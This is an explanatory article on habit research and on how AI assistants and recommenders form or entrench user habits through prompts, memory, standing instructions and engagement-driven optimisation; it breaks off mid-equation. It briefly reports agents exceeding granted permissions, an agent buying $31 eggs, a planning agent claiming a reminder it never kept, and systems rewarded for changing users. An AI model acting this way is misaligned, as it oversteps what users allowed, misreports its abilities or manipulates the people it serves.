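# How AI assistants in daily routines can shape and entrench user habits

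## How habits form, persist and break

AI assistants answer questions, make suggestions and increasingly carry out tasks such as ordering groceries or booking travel. Recommenders are related software that selects and ranks what a person sees in a shop, news feed or music app. Both can reach people at the same points every day, such as on waking or before dinner, and people who repeat an action in the same circumstances tend to form habits. An assistant can become part of a person's habits in two ways. The person may form a habit of using the assistant, or the assistant may help maintain another habit, such as how they shop, eat, travel or read the news. Either can happen without the other. Someone may open an assistant every morning without thinking but still make a fresh choice about breakfast each day, while someone who rarely consults one may still eat, at the same hour, what it suggested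 months ago.

The psychology of habit predates AI assistants. Most of it comes from studies of people drinking water, eating popcorn at the cinema and travelling by train, and of rats pressing levers.

### What a habit is

A habit is a learned link between a situation and an action, so that the situation triggers the action with little thought. The feature of the situation that triggers it is called the cue. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, mention entering the place where the action usually happens, finishing the action that usually comes before it, and meeting a person who is usually there. A time of day or a phone notification can also be a cue. Habits can extend to similar cues. In an example from *Habits in Dual Process Models*, a person who has learned to add sugar to coffee in their own cup will tend to add it in other cups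 too, because the cups share the features that matter.

Automaticity is the degree to which an action starts without deliberation or intention. Psychologists usually look for four signs: the action takes little effort, and the person is barely aware of it, did not intend it, and finds it hard to stop. An action can be partly automatic, showing some of these signs but not others.

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) borrow an example from two other psychologists, Kruglanski and Szumowska. A professor, lost in thought about a research project, walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows that it recently closed for renovations. Frequent use alone would not make this a habit, since a colleague who compares the entrances each morning and picks the nearest one could have used the same door just as often. In an ordinary week, the professor's habit, preference and intention all lead him to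 that door, so an observer could not tell which was guiding him. The closure distinguishes his habit from the other two, because he would prefer a door that opens and needs a different entrance to get to his office.

An entrenched habit continues after the reasons for it have changed, or is one the person would drop if they thought about it. The professor continued his habit for a few minutes at most after the reasons for it had changed, because a barrier stopped him. Most habits never meet a barrier and don't need one, because they lead people to do the right thing while leaving them free to think about something else.

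### How habits form

Habits usually start with actions people take to get something they want. As they repeat an action in the same setting, the setting, rather than the purpose, gradually comes to prompt it. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that each repetition strengthens a habit by less than the one before, so its strength rises steeply at first and then levels off. His evidence consisted of group averages from laboratory studies of people and animals, which did not show whether any individual followed such a curve.

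Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, looked at individuals. They recruited 96 volunteers, almost all of them postgraduate students, and asked each to choose a healthy action that they did not already do and to attach it to an event that happened once a day. People chose, for instance, to drink a bottle of water with lunch or to run for 15 minutes before dinner. For 84 days the volunteers reported on a website whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt. The researchers combined seven of these ratings into an automaticity score between 0 and 42, and fitted a curve to each person's scores:

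y = a − b·e^(−cx)

Here y is the automaticity score on day x, a is the plateau, b is the distance between the starting score and the plateau, and c sets how fast the score approaches the plateau. The score closes the same fraction of the remaining gap each day, so the daily gains get smaller. The median values were 35 for a, 30 for b and 0.042 for c. Someone with those values would start at a score of 5 and close about 4% of the remaining gap each day. That person would gain around 10 points in the first ten days and little more than 1 point between day 50 and day 60.

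This kind of curve approaches its plateau but never reaches it, so Lally and colleagues counted the days each person took to reach 95% of the plateau. The median was 66 days, and the range was 18 to 254.

The 66-day figure comes from 39 people. Fourteen of the 96 volunteers dropped out, and the curve fitted well for slightly under half of the other 82. The people it fitted badly had mostly performed the action less consistently, which suggests that many of them never formed a habit. The study ended on day 84, so every longer time, including the 254 days, comes from extending a fitted curve past the last data point. At least a quarter of the 39 had estimated times of 102 days or more. Participants also rated for themselves how automatic the action felt, and people may be poor judges of that.

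Missing a single day did little damage. Lally and colleagues found 140 cases where someone missed a day after three successful ones, and the automaticity score dropped by an average of 0.29 points. When people resumed the next day, their scores were slightly higher than before the lapse. Longer gaps may do more harm. In an earlier study of exercise by Armitage, people who missed a whole week were less likely to keep exercising.

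*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the experiments on health habits up to October 2023. The 20 studies had 2,601 participants and covered flossing, exercise, diet, drinking water and a few other behaviours. In the 12 studies whose results Singh and colleagues could pool, habit scores rose by 0.69 of a standard deviation from start to end, a fairly large change. But the change varied greatly between studies, and they judged 11 of the 20 to be at high risk of bias.

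Only four of the 20 studies measured how long a habit takes to form, and they differed too much for the reviewers to average them. One was the 2010 study by Lally and colleagues. Keller and colleagues, who studied healthy eating, reported a median of 59 days and a range of 4 to 335 days, but only 23% of their participants reached the researchers' threshold score for a habit. Fournier and colleagues had people stretch daily and reported a mean of 106 days for those who stretched in the morning and 154 days for those who stretched in the evening. In another study by Lally, participants estimated how long their habits had taken to form, and the mean estimate was 91 days.

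These results give no fixed number of days, and there are reasons to doubt that a better study would find one. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Studies count a habit as formed when a person reaches 95 per cent of their own plateau, when they reach a set score on a questionnaire, or when they recall it having formed. A mean also runs higher than a median when a few people take very long, so the mean of 154 days and the median of 59 days are not estimates of the same quantity. But individuals within a single study differ much more than the studies differ from each other, and an agreed definition would not remove that variation. Singh and colleagues trace the popular figure of 21 days to Maxwell Maltz's self-help book *Psycho-Cybernetics* and reject it. They advise people to expect two to five months, which is reasonable for someone planning to take up flossing, but leaves out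 people who had not formed a habit when measurement ended, a majority in Keller's study.

Singh and colleagues conclude that habits form more easily when the cue is clear and stable, the action is simple and the reward is immediate.

A stable cue matters because a habit has to attach to something that recurs. People who acted in a consistent setting ended up with stronger habits. The kind of cue seems to matter less. Keller and colleagues compared a clock time, such as nine in the morning, with a point in a routine, such as after breakfast, and found no significant difference. Lally and colleagues had chosen events over clock times because a person has to watch the clock to notice that it is nine. A scheduled notification removes the need to watch the clock.

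There is only limited evidence that simple actions become habits faster than complicated ones. In the 2010 study, the median time to form a habit was 59 days for drinking, 65 for eating and 91 for exercise, but each group had only 10 to 15 people and the difference was not statistically significant. Across pooled studies, habit scores rose more for flossing than for diet, though Singh and colleagues caution that the flossing programmes may just have been better.

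*Habits in Dual Process Models* describes reward as helping to form the link between cue and action, then becoming relatively unimportant once the link exists. The reward need not be a prize or a payment. Lally and colleagues gave no reward for performing the action and assumed that people found something satisfying in an action they had chosen themselves. Other researchers in the 2024 review found that self-chosen habits grew stronger than assigned ones, and that enjoyment accounted for part of the growth of exercise habits.

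### Why habits persist

If reward matters mainly at the beginning, an established habit should persist without it. Psychologists test this with outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the original procedure, in which a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less desirable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea, and returns the rat to the lever. No food arrives during this test, so the rat cannot learn anything new from pressing. Rats press less after moderate training, which shows that they were pressing to get food they wanted, but after extensive training they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

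In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tried a version of this on people. In their first experiment, 98 people at a campus cinema believed they were there to rate film trailers. Each received a bottle of water and a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after 15 minutes of trailers, then asked participants how much they had liked the popcorn and how often they ate it at the cinema. Another 60 people went through much the same procedure in a meeting room, with music videos instead of trailers. People with a strong popcorn habit disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did.

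In the cinema, participants with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. Those who seldom ate popcorn at films left much more of the stale popcorn. In the meeting room, the strong-habit participants ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh.

In a second experiment, all 89 participants ate in the cinema, but the researchers varied which hand they used. They fixed a handle to the box so that people had to hold it with one hand and eat with the other. People with strong habits again ate stale popcorn as readily as fresh when they used their usual hand, but they ate less of the stale popcorn when they used the other hand. The table shows Neal and colleagues' estimates of how much less stale popcorn than fresh people ate, in percentage points of the box.

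| Setting | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema (first experiment) | 30 less | 20 less | 10 less (not significant) |
| Meeting room (first experiment) | 11 less (borderline) | 17 less | 23 less |
| Cinema, usual hand (second experiment) | 12 less (borderline) | 1 less (not significant) | 9 more (not significant) |
| Cinema, other hand (second experiment) | no difference | 6 less | 13 less (borderline) |

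In the first experiment, the strong-habit group ate somewhat less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, and the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The common retelling, that habitual eaters ate the same amount of both, is therefore a little too strong. The researchers assigned the popcorn at random but not the setting, since they recruited the cinema group just before a film and the meeting-room group through flyers. They also measured habit by how often people ate popcorn at the cinema, though people can do something often without it being a habit. The pattern across the rows makes up for some of these weaknesses. If frequent popcorn eaters just cared less about taste, they should have eaten the stale popcorn in the meeting room too, and with either hand. The figures support the view that habit drives eating when the usual cue is present and the usual movement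 is possible, and that ordinary preference takes over when either is missing.

### The dispute over laboratory habits

The people in the cinema already had their habits when they arrived. Researchers still dispute whether they can create a habit in people through training, as they can in rats, and the answer affects how to recognise a habit.

For years the evidence that extra training can turn people's actions into habits came from one experiment, which Tricomi and colleagues published in 2009. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, some for one day and others for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept going. De Wit and colleagues looked for the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, two of which repeated the snack task, and none found it.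 In one of the five, students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist. Some had two practice trials for each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist in full view. If long practice had built a habit, the students with more training should have kept pressing the useless pedal more than the others, but they did not.

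Pool and colleagues, working across several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues, using brain scanning, later tried to repeat the snack experiment and also found no effect of training length. Most participants in both groups, including those with a single day of practice, kept pressing for the snack even after they had eaten too much of it. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so readily that one day of practice is enough, which would explain why more training made no difference.

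In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues argue that these participants had no habit and still wanted the snack. People who feel full know that nobody will make them eat what they earn. They may want it for later, think that a high total counts as doing well, or press keys because they are bored. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Among 107 students, one day and three days of training again gave similar results, but this time most people stopped responding for the devalued outcome. Those who carried on tended to have misunderstood the instructions about what had changed. Reanalysing Pool and Gera's data, the researchers likewise found that people kept pressing more when the snack had lost less of its appeal. *Kicking the habit* (2018) had raised a related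 objection to an earlier set of tasks, in which people knew enough about the outcomes to have been acting on purpose.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that longer training on a game-like phone app, used in everyday surroundings, made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the participants who engaged most with the app were more likely to keep adjusting their behaviour when the rewards lost their value, even though they had more practice and more rewards. When experimenters force people to respond very quickly, people give a practised response even though it is now wrong, but the same people get it right when they have a moment longer. This evidence suggests that people do acquire habits in the laboratory, and usually override them when they have time to think.

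Vázquez-Millán and colleagues make the stronger case about the snack task, mainly because their explanation predicts which individuals will look habitual and the reanalysed data support it. A habit that reaches full strength in one day would also be hard to reconcile with the slow habit formation that Lally and colleagues recorded. The other standard test besides devaluation has problems too. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test, in which responding begins to prevent the reward, does not detect habits in people.

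Calling a particular behaviour a habit therefore requires stronger evidence, though none of this casts doubt on the existence of everyday habits. Someone who carries on after a change may be acting from habit, may not have understood the change, or may still want what they are getting, and researchers can tell which only by checking that individual. The popcorn experiments partly meet this standard because each participant rated the popcorn they ate. In the second experiment, though, the key result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for those ratings, perhaps because the sample was small.

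### How habits break

*What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner et al., 2024) points out that there are several ways to disrupt a habit, and that the choice between them affects whether an unwanted behaviour returns. It also argues that habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a behaviour going. A person can lose the habit but continue the behaviour because they prefer it, or keep the habit but resist it every day.

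A change of surroundings, such as moving house, can break a habit by removing its cues. Neal and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of this effect, by Wood, Tam and Witt in 2005 and by Verplanken and colleagues in 2008. People continued their habits with little regard to their goals while they stayed in the same context, but followed their goals more closely once they had moved to a place without the old cues. Psychologists call this habit discontinuity. The studies observed changes that were happening anyway, so they cannot fully separate the loss of cues from other changes, such as a different bus route or a longer walk to the shops. Moving also doesn't necessarily improve behaviour, because it gives more influence to a person's current intentions, which may be better or worse than the old habit.

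Adding effort can disrupt a habit by interfering with the action, even when the cue stays the same. The handle on the popcorn box did this by making people eat with their non-dominant hand, which is only slightly harder. Neal and colleagues suggest that the awkwardness brings the movement back under deliberate control, and they recommend this approach to dieters, who can seldom avoid the kitchen. Their evidence covers only 15 minutes of one evening, so it does not show how long the effect would last, and a person who ate this way every night would presumably get good at it. Effort also matters while a habit is forming. Singh and colleagues note that friction, the resistance a person meets in doing something, can make a new habit slower to form, and that removing it helps.

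Sometimes an interruption forces people to try an alternative, and they find that they prefer it. A strike on the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time. In their working paper *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used electronic travel-card records from the weeks before and after the strike to follow 18,113 regular morning commuters. Of these, 6,946 had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. On 14 February, a week after normal service resumed, members of this group who had left their usual route during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be making a different journey than those who had not. In a magazine summary, Larcom and colleagues said that around one in 20 commuters stuck with a new route.

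That figure is the top of a range. When the researchers defined the affected group by station closures or by unusual journey times, the difference fell to between 1.2 and 2.8 points. They prefer the higher number because the other definitions leave many disrupted commuters in the comparison group. But their preferred definition also has a weakness, because people who are readier to vary their route would be more likely to leave it both during a strike and afterwards. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2017 reaches the same conclusion, apparently from a larger sample. Ormerod puts that sample at nearly 100,000 commuters in *Mind the gap*, a newspaper column from the same year.

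Larcom and colleagues think the strike changed commuters' routes by giving them information they had lacked, not by changing their habits. Two days is too short to form a habit, and after the strike many commuters kept experimenting, sometimes alternating between the old route and the new one before settling. Distances on the Underground map correspond only loosely to distances on the ground. Commuters from areas where the map is more distorted tended to change their routes more after the strike, as one would expect if the map had misled them. On average the affected commuters saved only about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey. Even so, the researchers calculate that a rational traveller would have refused to test an alternative only if one day's trial cost more than £380. They conclude that people experiment too little.

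Their argument against habit as an explanation is more convincing for commuters' new routes than for their old ones. Someone who had taken the same train for years may never have looked for a better one out of habit, or because the route seemed good enough, and travel records cannot distinguish the two. The strike differs usefully from a house move because every old cue, from the front door to the station entrance, was back in place on 7 February. Most commuters then returned to their former route, but some did not.

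## Tracing how an assistant enters a routine

The London commuters' cues were front doors, clocks and station entrances, which nobody had put there to keep people on a particular route. By contrast, the company behind an assistant decides when it sends a message, what the message suggests, how many taps it takes to accept, and what the software stores afterwards. Any of these decisions can help form or maintain a habit, so an investigator can learn a good deal by examining the product before studying its users.

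### Mapping features onto habits

One way to begin is to list the product's features and record five things about each: when and where the user meets it, what action it invites, whether the user or the software carries out that action, what the user gets and how soon, and what the system stores. The time and place may be the habit's cue, and what the user gets may be its reward. If the software carries out the action, the user may not be forming a habit at all. Stored information affects what the system suggests next and how much a user would lose by leaving, though it is not part of the habit itself. The list should also name the behaviour each feature may affect, since one feature may affect both how people use the assistant and how they live.

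Google's *Daily Brief* describes a Gemini assistant feature that scans a user's inbox, calendar and tasks, produces a summary every morning with suggested next steps, and adapts to the user's feedback. The cue could be the start of the day, the action is opening the summary, and the reward is knowing what needs attention without searching through email. The feature could create a habit of opening Gemini every morning, and its suggested next steps could also affect other habits, such as which messages a person answers first.

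Gemini also has a spoken version, which starts only when the user asks for it, according to Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*. If someone asks for it every morning while the kettle boils, the cue does not come from Google. That would be better evidence of a habit than opening a notification, because the person has to start the action without being prompted by the assistant.

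Such a list only produces guesses, but usage records can help check the ones about timing. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot, a random sample of about 144,000 a day from January to September 2025. The sample excluded business and school accounts. Software labelled each conversation by topic and purpose, and the researchers ranked the topics by hour, separately for phones and computers.

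On computers, work and careers overtook technology as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. On phones, health ranked first at every hour and in every month. Religion and philosophy rose in the rankings at night, and programming outranked games on weekdays but not at weekends. Phone use was also steadier over the year, with 11 combinations of topic and purpose appearing in the monthly top ten, compared with 20 on computers.

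Costa-Gomes and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, conclude that people have "rapidly integrated AI into the full texture of their lives". Their data support a weaker claim, that there are rhythms in the use of Copilot. They sampled conversations and did not follow individuals, so the health questions at seven in the morning could come from the same people every day or from different people who each asked once. The rankings also don't show how many conversations took place at each hour. People who ask about work during working hours may do so simply because they are working. To find a habit, researchers would need records of the same person returning at the same point in the day, week after week.

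### Prompts as cues

A proactive prompt is a message or suggestion that the assistant sends without being asked. If it comes at the same time every day, it can act as a stable cue.

ChatGPT can repeat a task on a schedule and notify the user by phone or email, according to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Free accounts can run a recurring task at most once a day, in a broad window such as the morning. Paid accounts can choose an exact time and repeat a task as often as every hour. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* recommends scheduling a morning digest to replace Pulse, an earlier feature that researched topics overnight and presented them as cards the next day. OpenAI announced the end of Pulse in June 2026, when it introduced a page for managing scheduled tasks, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026).

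Users don't set up every prompt themselves. Connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a weekly update on the user's finances, which continues until the user pauses or deletes it. The update is therefore a default, an option that takes effect if the user does nothing.

How people respond depends heavily on the prompt and the person. In *Interacting with Alexa*, Senette (2026) followed a woman with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months. A smart speaker addressed her by name and reminded her to take her medication, wear her glasses when going out and do household tasks. Some reminders came at fixed times, and others varied from day to day to hold her attention. She followed 1,280 of 1,350 prompts, or about 95%. She took her medication after all 270 reminders about it, compared with about half the time when a caregiver did most of the reminding.

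The study followed one person, and the earlier figure for her medication is only an estimate. Senette did not compare the speaker with a plain alarm or separate its influence from that of the caregiver, who stayed involved. The study therefore can't show how often other people would follow such prompts or how much Alexa itself contributed. It also can't show that taking the medication became a habit, since a reminder came first and she did not have to start on her own. The speaker was off throughout August 2025, which might have shown what she did without it. But Senette reports only her use of the speaker, which reached its highest monthly level in September, when the speaker came back.

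*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) found more resistance. The researchers gave 12 graduate students a planning agent called PITCH for 14 days. It messaged them each morning to ask about their plans and each evening to ask how the day had gone, at times the students had chosen. Ten of the 12 took up at least one suggestion, such as breathing deeply between meetings, and 11 refused at least one. Students left the agent's last message unanswered in 109 of the 336 conversations (32.4%). After one student mentioned a migraine, PITCH proposed a session of focused work three more times before the student wrote "No thanks".

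In one version of PITCH, each conversation had its own goal, such as mindfulness or exercise. With this version, students accepted suggestions more often (10.5% of their turns compared with 6.6%) but also refused more often (3.7% compared with 1.2%). More specific prompts may therefore change people's behaviour more but also annoy them more.

The woman in Senette's study probably followed more prompts partly because they were about things she needed to do anyway, while PITCH often suggested changes to how students worked. The two studies also counted different things, so their percentages cannot be compared.

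Fourteen days is too short for most habits to form, but five of the students sent PITCH updates between the scheduled check-ins, including one who had finished three tasks and was "having lunch now". These messages resemble a habit more than replies to the check-ins do, because no prompt came just before them. But Abbas and colleagues think the students felt accountable to the agent, which could explain the messages without a habit.

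### Less effort and quick rewards

People tend to repeat an action more often when it takes less effort. Before she had Alexa, the woman in Senette's study had given up on a tablet because its menus and icons frustrated her, and she listened to music on an MP3 player. With Alexa, she could ask for a song aloud. She spoke to it roughly 600 to 850 times in most months, mainly to play music and control the device, and most often between six and seven in the evening.

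Alexa also became easier to use with practice. At first the user had to repeat about 20% of commands after a failure, but by the end she had to repeat fewer than 10%. She had learned which phrases Alexa recognised, and some of that knowledge would be useless with another assistant. Greater ease can therefore encourage repeated use and make alternatives harder by comparison.

An assistant that answers quickly and reliably also rewards the user immediately. Depounti and Natale (2025), in *Wild dreams and small routines*, interviewed 20 women who used Replika, a chatbot that people treat as a friend or partner. One of them, Julie, could not find paneer in a supermarket and messaged her Replika. It suggested tofu, chatted with her while she shopped and kept her company while she cooked. She solved her problem quickly and enjoyed the trip, and both gave her a reason to message it the next time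 she shopped.

Unreliable answers should have the opposite effect. PITCH promised one student a reminder about a database course, then had no record of it the next day. Four of the 12 students ran into similar gaps between the agent's claimed and actual abilities, which Abbas and colleagues warn could erode trust.

Replika also gives users Coins and Gems for logging in seven days in a row. This rewards the visit itself, whatever the user does during it, which raises the separate question of whether a company is optimising for return visits. Two of the women told Depounti and Natale that they prioritised logging in for the rewards. A third tried to, but often broke her streak because she forgot to close the chat window, which she had to do for the app to count her visit. She said this didn't worry her much.

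Most of the women talked to Replika every day, typically in the morning and again after work. Depounti and Natale recruited them from online Replika communities, and all of them already logged in at least daily, so the interviews cannot show how common such routines are. The interviews also don't show how automatic the routines were, though one woman called her evening conversation "a treat", which suggests that she looked forward to it and chose it.

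### Suggestions drawn from past behaviour

A recommender, or an assistant that works like one, usually predicts what people want from what they did before. It puts a familiar option first. People often take the first option because that is easiest, and their choice then becomes further evidence that they like it.

Suppose a household buys one brand of coffee on 60% of its shopping trips and other brands on the rest. An assistant then starts suggesting that brand every time. If the household accepts the suggestion without thought 80% of the time and otherwise chooses as before, the brand's share rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The household likes the coffee no more than it did before, but a system that infers preferences from purchases would estimate that the preference had grown from 60% to 92%.

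Current products have the features that could create this loop. Amazon says customers can ask its shopping assistant to reorder everything they used for last week's pumpkin pie. The morning digest that OpenAI recommends draws on a user's "recurring interests". But the loop is not inevitable. OpenAI designed Pulse to mix familiar topics with new ones, and a grocery assistant could do the same with food.

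If the loop affects someone, the range of things they buy, read or listen to should narrow after the suggestions begin. Narrowing alone is weak evidence, since people also stop experimenting when they find something they like.

### Standing instructions

With a standing instruction, an assistant repeats a task until someone tells it to stop. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping assistant lets customers schedule actions such as adding healthy children's snacks to the cart each month or restocking household items. Instructions can include conditions. In an example that Digital Commerce 360 (2026) quotes, the assistant adds sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought any for two months. With these scheduled actions, the customer still reviews the cart and pays. A separate feature, Auto-Buy, automatically buys a product once it reaches a target price, according to Axios'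 *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

A behaviour that an agent repeats in this way is not the user's habit, because no cue prompts the user to act. The parent who once picked up snacks on reaching the third aisle had a habit. After the parent delegates the purchase, a computer schedule triggers it, regardless of where the parent is or what state of mind they are in. The purchase records of a family whose cart fills with the same food every month could look exactly like those of a habitual shopper, but the two respond differently to change.

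Moving house can break a shopping habit, but a standing instruction continues once someone updates the address. The instruction is easier to stop deliberately, because a person can cancel it in a few seconds but has to resist a habit each time the cue appears. Unwanted instructions usually continue because nobody reconsiders them.

When a shopping agent stops, the purchases stop immediately, whereas a person with an active shopping habit would have kept shopping. The user must then choose again, perhaps without knowing current prices or what is in the cupboard. An old shopping habit might return if its cues are still there, although it might be weaker after long delegation.

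A user who delegates a task can still form habits around it. Someone who approves a grocery cart every week may start approving it without reading the list. The family may also form habits around what arrives, such as eating the same cereal every morning, a habit the agent supports by keeping the cereal in stock.

Past failures of delegation give reasons to watch for both inattention and careless approval. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. In 44 incidents, an agent's permissions or decisions went beyond the purpose they were granted for, in some cases because the permission outlasted the conditions that justified it. In 56, the agent's behaviour had drifted from its role or from what the user now wanted. Wang and colleagues also warn that users can fall into approving actions without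 checking them. These counts cover only publicly reported failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

An agent sometimes makes a purchase that reflects neither the user's habits nor their instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31. Anyone studying habits through purchase records would need to exclude such orders first.

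Some products limit how long an instruction can continue unnoticed. ChatGPT may automatically pause an inactive task, and it may ask for approval before it sends a message or changes data elsewhere. But users can set a recurring task to "Never end".

### Memory and the cost of leaving

An assistant that remembers a user can give better answers with less explanation from them. The user would have to teach a new assistant the same things again, so memory creates a switching cost, which is the time, money, data or effort a person loses by changing to an alternative. One Replika user, Jasmine, relied on the chatbot to choose food that suited a health problem. She said she had trained it and that "now my preferences are downloaded into him".

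Some products need this information to work at all. OpenAI required users of Pulse to turn on ChatGPT's memory. Google now offers Daily Brief free in the United States, but users must turn on Gemini's memory and give it access to their Google Workspace data, according to Android Central's *Gemini's Daily Brief drops its subscription fee*. Amazon's shopping assistant relies heavily on keeping customers' shopping and conversation history across devices, according to Axios.

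An assistant's memory of a user is a form of lock-in, meaning any condition that keeps people with a product when an alternative would suit them better. It can keep people who have no habit of using the assistant. Someone may think carefully about leaving, estimate how long it would take to explain their preferences to a competing assistant, and decide to stay. Letting people transfer their stored preferences would help that person, but would do little for someone who opens the assistant without thinking.

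### Three months of groceries

In an invented example, a household of two adults and two children uses an assistant for its weekly shop for 13 weeks. At six every Sunday evening, the assistant sends a notification with a list compiled from the family's old orders. One parent edits the list and pays. In the fifth week, the parent sets up a standing instruction for the assistant to fill the cart, and now only has to approve it. In the ninth week, the parent also lets the assistant pay for the whole cart, which goes further than Amazon's scheduled actions. Meanwhile, one child has stopped liking yoghurt, and a cheaper shop has opened on the way home from work.

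The table sets out how each route might affect this household.

| Route | Behaviour affected | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt as cue | Opening the assistant on Sunday evening | The parent opens it at six even when no notification comes |
| Less effort | Ordering through the assistant instead of going to a shop | Trips to the shops fall once approving an order takes one tap |
| Quick, reliable answers | Asking the assistant about food during the week | The parent asks it what to cook before looking in the fridge |
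| Suggestions from past purchases | Which foods the family buys and eats | The family buys fewer different products, and new ones appear only when someone adds them by hand |
| Standing instruction | Purchases that the parent no longer makes | Yoghurt keeps arriving and nobody eats it |
| Memory | Staying with the assistant | The parent considers the cheaper shop but doesn't want to enter everyone's allergies and preferences again |

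Most of these signs have other explanations. The parent may make fewer trips to the shops because of a busy month at work. If the parent stops editing the list, the list may have improved or the parent may have stopped reading it. The yoghurt suggests the parent stopped reading, because a parent who read the list would have removed it.

The parent pays for or approves eight orders before handing over payment, and the task changes halfway through. In the study by Lally and colleagues, people typically needed about two months of daily repetition to form a habit, so eight Sundays are unlikely to have produced a strong habit of approving orders. During the same 13 weeks, the children have eaten about 90 breakfasts in the same kitchen, mostly from the same few boxes. If the assistant has helped to entrench any habit in this household, it is more likely to involve the children's breakfast than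 the parent's shopping.

Suppose the service fails in week 14 and no delivery comes. A parent who has a habit of using the assistant may still open it on Sunday evening. If the children ask for the usual cereal and an adult goes out to buy it, the family has a breakfast habit or likes the cereal. If everyone eats toast without complaint, they were probably eating the cereal because it came in the weekly order. And if the parent goes to the cheaper shop, leaves out the yoghurt and wishes the family had done this weeks ago, the old order had continued through inattention.

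## Checking what the system is optimised for

The company behind that grocery assistant may have wanted quick orders and few complaints. Filling the list from old orders achieved both, and the children eating the same cereal every morning may have been a side effect. Another company might send the same Sunday message because it expects parents to start opening the app without being prompted. The two families would behave alike, so an investigator could not tell the companies' aims apart by watching the families. The investigator has to find out what each company measures, what it rewards the software for, and how it decides which version to keep.

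### Deliberate and incidental shaping

Habit-building is deliberate when people at a company choose a feature because they expect it to make use habitual, and incidental when a habit follows from a choice they made for another reason. Internal messages disclosed in court cases sometimes show which it was.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. People engaged with the campaign, and the recommender learned from their behaviour and changed the mix of topics in their feeds. They remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The platform had not planned this effect, but the researchers add that platforms could run such campaigns deliberately to discover what people like.

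Companies also train software on proxies for return visits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an assistant trained to earn "Love" reactions from its users. The developers justify this choice partly by noting that people who give such reactions tend to keep using the product. Return visits therefore influenced what the assistant learned, even though they weren't its direct training target. The developers also warn that a system trained on these reactions alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

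Sometimes a system's stated goal is to get users to return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) sets out an ideal objective for recommending Pins, the images that people save on Pinterest. The reward is 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set time after the recommendation, and 0 otherwise. In practice, the recommender learns from substitutes that are available sooner, such as clicks, saves and downloads. Even this objective doesn't prove that anyone wanted to create habits, because people also return to things they find useful.

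Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube stopped optimising mainly for clicks and began optimising for watch time and session length. Optimising for clicks rewards misleading titles, so the change may have helped viewers, but it also rewarded keeping them on the site for longer. *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that two accounts of the change can both be accurate but differ on whose interests it mainly served.

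The rewards that build a habit can also come from other users. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) argues that social media platforms teach people to share whatever attracts recognition, until the platform's cues prompt them to share without much thought about the content. In its studies of 2,476 participants, the 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared. These people also shared news that conflicted with their own politics, which is hard to explain by partisan bias. They had formed their habits before the research began, so these figures alone can't show that the platforms' rewards created them. But the paper also reports that a different reward structure could build a habit of sharing accurate news. The platforms rewarded sharing, and the habit applied to true and false stories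 alike, though presumably no platform set out to spread false ones.

### Why a score can reward changing the user

A simple model shows how a system can come to shape people without anyone intending it:

u(t+1) = f(u(t), a(t))

Here u(t) is the user's state at time t, including their tastes, beliefs and habits, and a(t) is what the system does, such as sending a message or putting one product first. The function f describes how the state changes in response. The company gives the system a score r at each step, for instance 1 if the user replies and 0 otherwise, and the system tries to maximise the total:

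J = r(u(0), a(0)) + γ·r(u(1), a(1)) + γ²·r(u(2), a(2)) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later scores count. When γ is 0, the system optimises for the present step only, and as γ approaches 1, its horizon lengthens and scores further in the future count for more.

Suppose the system changes its first action slightly and keeps its later actions the same. Over the first two steps, the effect on the total is

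∂r/∂a(0) + γ · ∂r/∂u(1) · ∂f/∂a(0)

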